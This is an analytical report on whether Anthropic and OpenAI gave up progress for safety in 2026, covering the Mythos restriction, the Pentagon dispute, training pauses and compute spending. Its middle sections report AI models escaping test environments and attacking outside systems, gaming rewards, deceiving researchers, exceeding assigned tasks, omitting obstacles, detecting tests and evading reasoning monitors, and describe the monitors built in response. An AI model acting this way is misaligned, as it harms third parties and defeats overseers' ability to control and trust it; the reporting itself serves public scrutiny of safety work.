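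Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose what to do next in a research session. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and another copy of Claude judged whether the researcher's next step or the model's was better. It preferred Mythos's step 64% of the time. But at moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. On this evidence, Claude is useful for catching mistakes but doesn't yet have better judgement than the people it works with.

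Some of this research was safety work. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to improve a method for getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one, a problem that OpenAI's superalignment team had studied in 2023. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best they closed. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

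By then Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, but the essay says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Speeding up one part of the work also leaves the other parts as slow as before. If Claude makes tasks that took half of a project's original time four times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic had already found that people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

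Even a modest speed-up changes the overall effect of restricting Mythos. If Anthropic made 10% more progress than usual during the nine weeks because its staff had Mythos, while its rivals kept to their normal pace, its lead grew by about 0.9 weeks. Anthropic would have had most of this speed-up even if it had released the model, but its rivals could then have used Mythos too.

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of Mythos, its best model, but it had little spare computing power to serve more customers and might have had to ration the model anyway. According to Particle News, demand had strained its supply so much that it rented a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's operations. Still, Anthropic kept the restriction for almost six weeks after AISI found that a publicly available competitor was comparable, whereas Google began rushing out products within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

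### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses is probably the best evidence that it will accept an avoidable loss. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web (October 2026) recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The Pentagon also ended its contracts with the company, according to Particle News.

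The courts have split over the response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

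Fortune reported that the dispute could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, according to Anintent. A loss of $3 billion a year would be about 6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May. Some of Anthropic's investors also complained that Amodei would not take advice from experienced technology executives, even about the Pentagon, according to a profile in The Information that the Chinese site 凤凰网 translated in *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026).

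Anthropic could have avoided much of this by accepting the government's terms. It sacrificed money and political goodwill by refusing, but the refusal did not directly slow its research. A company can limit how customers use a model and still build the next one as fast as possible.

### Amodei's list

In his November essay, Amodei supports his statement about giving up revenue and "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" with a link to his October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had questioned what kind of company Anthropic was. In the reply, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that he considered good for safety and "very costly to us commercially". The table adds the first Claude and sorts the main items by what Anthropic gave up.

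| Act | Main cost | Effect on Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the first Claude, 2022 to early 2023 | The chance to launch the first popular chatbot | Possibly large in the market; no known effect on training |
| Restricting Mythos, April to June 2026 | About nine weeks of general sales | Small, because staff kept using the model |
| Refusing certain military uses | Government contracts and goodwill | Indirect, through lost revenue |
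| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Revenue | Indirect; may also protect the lead, because Chinese rivals cannot buy access |
| Strict filters on biological questions | Customers with legitimate questions that the filters block | Slight |
| Backing SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety | Political goodwill | Slight, because the law also binds rivals |
| Backing controls on chip exports | Political goodwill | May lengthen the lead over China |
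| Publishing long safety reports | Staff time and some bad publicity | Slight |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Shareholders' wealth | None directly |

The biological filters had only a small effect on the lead, but they deserve more credit than that effect alone would earn them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and had blocked what may have been real attempts.

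But none of the acts on Amodei's list slowed the training of a model, as far as the public record shows. His claim is about the *commercial* lead, and is plausible in that sense. The argument for a careful leader also requires the leader to give up progress. The best candidate for an example of this is the training delay he disclosed in November 2026, after he wrote the list.

Several of the nine items on Calvin's own list concern capability work. Anthropic had formed a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and pointed out that they came before his call to slow frontier AI development. That fairly answers a charge of hypocrisy, but it also means Anthropic was working to extend its lead in the same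 year it made the sacrifices on his list.

Calvin also objected that Anthropic's latest safety framework had dropped its promise to slow down or stop even if other developers did not. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. After the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the company had said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that it could have better handled this comment, a letter to Congress, and a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws.

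Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices, and he doesn't think any of them was a scheme. He thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases, some of them not obvious to the public. When Amodei repeated the claim in November, Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. If he is right about the forced decisions, the list overstates how much Anthropic did voluntarily, but outsiders can't tell which items to remove.

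### Growth and the share listing

These choices have not visibly hurt Anthropic's results. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion in May. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, the month it restricted Mythos. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and at about $965 billion six months later.

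Amodei could still be right, since Anthropic might have grown even faster without these sacrifices. Some customers may also have chosen Claude because of them, which would fit his idea of a race to the top. But Anthropic's position has improved so quickly that the company has not yet shown what it would do if caution made it fall behind.

Anthropic confidentially filed to list its shares on June 1, three days before it published *When AI builds itself*. The timing made some people suspicious of the essay's call for an option to pause. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider the essay "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

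The public filing followed in October. In it, Anthropic warns that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company nevertheless plays down both these dangers and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals, and concludes that it will not slow frontier development on its own. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's plans than an essay by its chief executive.

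In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf was responding to the September essay and wrote before the training delay. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require its competitors to adopt practices it already has.

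Karpf's test is less decisive than it looks, because a later listing would not in itself make any model safer and the new shareholders will have limited power to hurry the company. The founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company is probably under more pressure from its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic will need to grow rapidly to pay for them, whoever owns its shares.

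A different objection starts from what Anthropic's leaders believe. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that people who think a technology could kill everyone, but build it because others would do so less safely, must do everything they can to change that situation. By this standard, being the most careful company in the race is not enough.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly "change who the front-runner is". That is true of a long pause, but a company three months ahead could stop for one month and still be in front. In June 2026 Anthropic did not offer to stop for even that long on its own.

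## The training pauses and withheld models of August to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, citing safety. Until then, both had mostly delayed releases while continuing to train. These pauses are the most direct evidence so far of whether a leading developer will slow its own progress.

The pauses affected two stages of training. In pre-training, a new model learns from an enormous amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as repairing a program and is rewarded for attempts that score well. Halting RL delays models that already exist in rough form, while postponing pre-training delays the next generation.

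### OpenAI's two-week halt

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there had been warning signs for weeks, and that OpenAI found evidence that its own training may have encouraged some of the behaviour.

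OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the response. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let this work resume piece by piece under stricter rules. It also halted RL for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold when the post came out.

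The second trigger was OpenAI's Astra model. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI continued a good deal of work during the halt, including smaller training runs and evaluations, and some of Astra's training already met the new rules. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon but that the halt would delay later ones, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

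OpenAI used the time mainly for security and monitoring. It better isolated its research computers from the internet and from one another, and moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. It also extended automatic monitoring to all RL training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitor flags a probable breach and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work.

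The monitoring may slow OpenAI down more than the two-week halt did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity being monitored. At that rate, a ten-week training run consisting entirely of monitored activity would take 12 weeks on the same chips. RL also uses chips to update the model, so the real slowdown is smaller, but it recurs with every run. OpenAI's estimate is one of the few published measurements of any part of the safety tax.

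OpenAI's pause was somewhat less voluntary than the argument for a careful leader requires, because it followed an accident and OpenAI's own written policy called for slowing down. But OpenAI could have weakened that policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause. OpenAI followed its policy while investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. It had taken its promise of computing power for superalignment much less seriously.

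### Anthropic's pause in the same weeks

Anthropic first suggested that it had no need to do the same, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused the riskier RL tasks for its unreleased models for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by August 31. The pause was therefore probably under way when Anthropic made the earlier statement.

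Anthropic was also responding to accidents. On July 30, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own.

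During the pause, the company built a monitor that can block a model from leaving its test environment, end the task and alert a person. It moved its riskiest tests to better isolated systems and searched the records of earlier tests for escapes. It found that models had exploited faults in how it had set up some test environments, but it found no case in which a model had compromised anything outside them.

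Anthropic also studied why models behave this way by training one on 80 real RL tasks that made cheating possible. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to get a high score. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to that degree. This kind of safety work needs a capable model, which supports Amodei's point that researchers can now make better use of extra time.

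The August post also disclosed earlier sacrifices that no public accident had prompted. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month, reviewed them, and withdrew more than 10% until staff had fixed them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features.

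These measures slowed Anthropic somewhat, but the month-long freeze applied to changes in the training tasks, and the company did not say that training itself stopped. Removing broken tasks also improves the model. The transfer of 150 engineers is a clearer sacrifice, because customers would notice the missing features sooner than the extra security.

### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline reached the public internet during a training run. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached reviewers three minutes later. The incident was less serious than the one in July, and this time the monitoring worked.

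OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then decided to halt all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the wider halt on September 25 and resumed RL and internal use on October 1, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. The pause lasted 11 days counted from the incident, but the wider halt may have lasted as few as six.

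ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers ran normally throughout the pause. OpenAI used the time to fix the gap in its defences and attack its own systems to look for others. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that it also barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one with more alignment training. Losing the run could have set OpenAI back more than the pause did, but the company did not say how far the run had got.

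No government forced OpenAI to stop, and in the week of the announcement President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". But the company was under pressure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer.

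OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Three weeks after it resumed, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders look. But if the flaws existed on October 1, the pause was too short to find them.

OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. News broke on September 28 that the company had cancelled the launch planned for October. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI told CTV News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar",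 according to *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026).

Cancelling the release cost OpenAI sales but did not necessarily slow its research. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since few businesses want an assistant that deceives them. But the decision is stronger evidence than the delay of GPT-2 in 2019, because this time OpenAI had paying customers and close competitors.

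OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's November 2026 post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The extra weeks may have fixed the worst faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, but they did not make the new model safer in every respect.

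### A delay with no accident behind it

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Its existing models stayed on sale. He said the purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of finished models) to other projects, including alignment.

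The other pauses all followed accidents. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei said this one was not a response to any security incident or credible concern about one. Anthropic was arguably the leading developer at the time, so this pause is the closest match to what the argument for a careful leader predicts.

It did come under some outside pressure, though. Six days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Calls for new restrictions were also growing in Washington.

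The Axios report relied on insiders, who may be more worried than their colleagues. But neither company dismissed the worry. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. A company whose models are hard to control has a selfish reason to improve its controls before it trains a stronger one. A delay for that reason would be sensible rather than generous, but it would still be a precaution.

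Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. He called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. As he describes it, safety researchers could still use the model at once, which could give them a short head start.

How much work researchers lose during the wait depends on how much better the new model is. If it would let them do 20% more work than the old one, they would lose 2.8 days of work at the old pace over 14 days. If it would double their output, they would lose 14 days. The rule therefore delays research more as self-improvement speeds up, which is sensible. The loss is smaller if Anthropic would have spent part of those two weeks testing the model anyway.

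### What the companies did meanwhile

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, less than seven weeks after slowing the model's development, and followed it with two more models, Sol and Luna. On September 29, four days after announcing the second pause, it released another model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, according to the French site Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). A company can consistently halt training to fix its research systems and still sell models it has already made safe enough, but OpenAI's product releases that month showed little sign of a pause.

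The companies also used models they had not released. On October 6, five days after its second pause ended, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. On October 18, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991.

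Some of this work might have been possible even during the pause, which covered training, evaluation and the use of tools, because a model that only writes out a proof needs no tools. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

Anthropic used its unreleased models in similar ways. One produced the proof behind Alman and Vassilevska Williams's October 2026 paper *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. So Anthropic was giving at least one outside company access to an unreleased model in the month it postponed its next pre-training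 run.

These results are in mathematics, not AI research, and they do not show that either company broke its word. But a model that can settle such problems can probably also help design its successor. If so, both companies kept one of the main benefits of being ahead while they held something back. Axios reported on November 24 that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Such a policy would be a lasting release delay rather than a training pause. Anthropic fairly replied to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

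By September 2, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed pauses, but Google and the other leading laboratories had not, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). On November 18, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Three weeks earlier, its Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users, had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index, as the testing firm announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

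The timing suggests that OpenAI lost some advantage by being cautious, since Google reached the top in the month for which OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 Astra. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that model would have scored higher. The loss also did not last, as Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model, Gemini 4 Neon, third in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The number of releases is weak evidence of which companies paused training, because they may have trained the models months earlier. OpenAI itself released at least five models between September and November. If Google did train without interruption in August and September, the benefit would appear mainly in its 2027 models.

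### The petition and the proposed limits

Before the leading companies disclosed these pauses, people who worked at them had joined a public call for a slower pace, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Several prominent safety experts signed it, and Axios described the frontier companies as having joined forces behind it. Anthropic described its involvement more narrowly, saying that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed, and that the letter called for greater coordination on pacing.

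The letter is good evidence of what people at the companies believed. It is weaker evidence of what a company would give up, because coordinated pacing would slow everyone. But if Fudenberg and Koh are right that a leader's caution can depend on what it expects of its rival, even a non-binding letter could help. Disclosing real pauses probably did more, since a rival can see that the company gave something up.

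On November 30, hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed limits of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reported the proposal for The Next Web in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

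OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about each next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a score that nobody may go below without the required safeguards.

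Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more RL.

The last objection is the most serious. RL can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would restrict pre-training but not RL. Both companies had traced some of the summer's misbehaviour to RL, so a rule that moved effort from pre-training to RL could make models riskier without changing their official score.

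Others doubted that the proposal amounted to much. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, suggested that Altman could act on his concern himself, since he runs one of the companies setting the pace.

That criticism is a little unfair to a company that had paused twice in three months. But OpenAI gave up nothing by making the proposal, which would probably have restrained the leader first, because the company in front reaches each limit before the others and may have to wait while they catch up. OpenAI was second to Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in November, so it stood to gain from such a rule. Because Anthropic was ahead, Kaplan's offer to collaborate is more impressive, provided that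 Anthropic would accept limits on some better measure.

### Reasons for doubting the pauses

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Lotz reported that both companies had acknowledged the competitive costs of slowing down. Neither company quantified these costs, and sceptics have given several reasons to think that they were small or that the companies' motives were mixed.

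Some commenters on OpenAI's August announcement suspected it was marketing, according to 刘. One worried that safety pauses would become the laboratories' standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. A laboratory could just as easily use a safety pause to hide a shortage of chips. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to begin pre-training in November, it gave up nothing by postponing the run.

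The suggestion that the August and September pauses were a cover for poor training runs is unconvincing. A company hiding a poor training run would be unlikely to announce that its models had attacked strangers' computers. Others also knew about some of the incidents, including Hugging Face, which was a victim, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which was a tester.

The suspicion is harder to dismiss for Anthropic's November delay, which no public event prompted. Demand for Claude had outgrown Anthropic's computing power earlier in the year, and the company may have used the chips meant for pre-training to serve customers instead. The transfer of more than 100 employees is evidence against this, but it was a smaller sacrifice if those people had no run to work on. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how it used those chips.

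A second suspicion is that the November delay was meant to help Anthropic's share listing, whose timing had already made some people doubt the company's June essay. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* mentioned an analysis arguing that warnings about Mythos were meant to raise the company's valuation. The timing of the delay does not fit this suspicion well. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days later, too late to affect the price at which it had sold those shares. If anything, the delay was bad news for investors who had just bought shares in a fast-growing company.

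Anthropic had planned to start the run in November but made the delay public only after the share sale, and it is unclear why. It may have decided on the delay late in the month, or it may have held the news back until the shares were sold. These explanations would lead to very different conclusions about how willing it was to accept a setback in front of its investors.

Another charge is that the leading companies want regulation that would keep others out. The same blog post quotes TechRadar's version, "they want to build a moat". Amodei's November essay asks for risk assessments, compulsory testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. Rich companies could comply with these rules more easily than new ones.

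But other parts of the essay go against Anthropic's interest. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening the rules that let people sue AI companies for harm. A company looking for protection would normally ask for a single national rule and a shield from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, usually a critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agreed with Amodei on both points. Six weeks without a new training run also slow a company by the same amount whether it wants safer models or more lenient regulators.

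The best-supported objection is that the pauses were too short to matter. Axios observed in August that both companies were taking measures but "neither is stopping". Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* accused them of paying lip service to guardrails while pressing ahead internally. Amodei himself had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a six-week pause is only about 12% of one year.

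Amodei considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow it just enough to proceed safely. But the pauses so far have mostly given the companies time to repair security that should already have been adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic needed most of August to bring their test environments under better control. That work was worthwhile, but it is far from learning how to align a much more capable system.

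### How much of a lead the pauses used

The table applies the formula for the share of a lead spent, assuming a lead of 13 weeks. That length is in line with Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The third column assumes that the company made no progress during the halt and that no rival slowed down. The fourth assumes that it made half its normal progress. Anthropic said only that its August pause lasted "several weeks", so the three-week figure is a guess.

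| Pause | Length | Most it could use of a 13-week lead | If half of normal progress continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on models meant for release, summer | 2 weeks | 15% | 8% |
| Anthropic: riskier RL tasks, August | 3 weeks (assumed) | 23% | 12% |
| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models, September | 6 to 11 days | 7% to 12% | 3% to 6% |
| Anthropic: next pre-training run, November to January | At least 6 weeks | 46% | 23% |

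OpenAI's two pauses lasted at most about three and a half weeks in total, or 27% of such a lead. This total excludes its largest RL run, which was still on hold on August 18 and may have stayed on hold much longer, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which was a withheld release.

The summer pauses probably used up much less than the table's maximum. Both companies stopped only some RL and continued with other research. They also paused at around the same time. If each lost a week of progress, neither gained on the other, and only companies that carried on, perhaps including Google, gained on them. OpenAI was arguably behind Anthropic by then, so its pauses might be better described as widening a gap than as spending a lead.

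Anthropic's November delay is by far the largest. It held up only one stage of training, and staff could still improve existing models and prepare data for the postponed run. If between half and four-fifths of normal progress continued, the delay would set Anthropic back by 1.2 to three weeks, or 9% to 23% of a 13-week lead. The estimates of continued progress are guesses, because Anthropic has not published its schedule. The setback would be larger if the next model was going to greatly speed up Anthropic's research, because that help would also come later.

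By this measure, a leading developer has probably spent at least a tenth of its lead on safety without an accident forcing it to. None of the earlier episodes clearly shows this. In early December, it is too soon to know how Anthropic will use the time. In April, it let engineers return from security work only after their teams had met strict criteria. If it applies a similar test to the postponed run and delays it again because the work is unfinished, that will be much stronger evidence than a six-week delay with a start date already expected.

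## Money, staff, computing power and testing time

OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how much their pauses cost, but their routine spending on safety should be easier to measure. If leaders use their advantage for safety, a company that moves ahead should give safety a larger share of its money, staff, computing power and time than it did before, or than its rivals do. Companies publish very little data to check this against, and the few available figures mostly measure different things.

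### Computing power

The most useful figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, days after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown.

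The estimate covers about a week, and a single large training run could change it a good deal. The week also came before Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems, so the share may have risen since. The 6% covers only research computing. Anthropic also uses a lot of chips to serve customers, so safety research gets less than 6% of the company's total computing.

Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported. That's a fair point, because a team that studies how a finished model behaves can do excellent work with a small fraction of the chips used to train it. A developer that gives safety research a small share of its chips isn't necessarily putting little effort into it.

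Anthropic has not published a matching figure for 2023, when it was behind OpenAI, so it is unclear from the 6% figure whether taking the lead changed its priorities. Google has published no comparable figure. The closest for OpenAI is the New Yorker's estimate that the superalignment team got one to two percent of the company's computing power when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Anthropic's share looks several times larger, but it covers all the company's safety work and is calculated without the chips that serve customers, while OpenAI's covers one team and is a share of all its computing power.

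OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company will not pass this cost on to customers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The 20% is also easy to misread as a share of all OpenAI's computing power. If monitoring covered half of the company's research computing, it would add 10 units to every 100, or about 9% of the new total. That would be more than Anthropic's entire safety share, so a company's figure can depend heavily on whether it counts monitoring as safety work.

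Anthropic said it reports computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). So far, outsiders have to rely on the company's own figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a common standard under which each company would log every job its chips run, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals, and the company would describe a random sample of the projects it had classed as not improving capabilities.

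They count any work that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. Under this rule, research on human feedback would probably count as capability work, and Anthropic's 6% might be lower.

Dean and Larsen think that auditors with extra safeguards could keep errors to about 6%, even if a company had a strong incentive to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, the error could be as large as the share Anthropic reported for safety.

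The amount of computing power a leader still uses for capability research may be a better measure of whether it is giving up progress than the share it uses for safety. In their worked example, which uses invented percentages, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its computing power for capability research. After it slows down, 20% goes to capability research and 51% to serving customers. A company could therefore slow its research drastically while barely increasing its safety share, and earn more revenue as it did so.

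### Money

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI based these figures on press reports of OpenAI's total bill and on its own estimates of what each model cost to train.

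This breakdown does not list safety separately. If the superalignment team got one to two percent of the $5 billion, that would be $50 million to $100 million a year, a tenth to a fifth of the cost of the final training runs. The comparison is rough because the New Yorker's percentages referred to all of the company's computing power and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

The breakdown also helps explain why a lead is hard to keep. Epoch AI points out that a competitor that learns what worked at the frontier can skip most of the exploration and copy the result for a fraction of the cost. A leader that spends ten times as much as a follower may therefore not be far ahead.

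OpenAI's spending on computing power has grown quickly. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research computing at a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also reports that in 2026 OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power of all kinds, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI has not said how much of either sum was for safety.

Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A chart by R&D World puts its research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, more than either of the drug companies Merck and Eli Lilly spent on continuing research.

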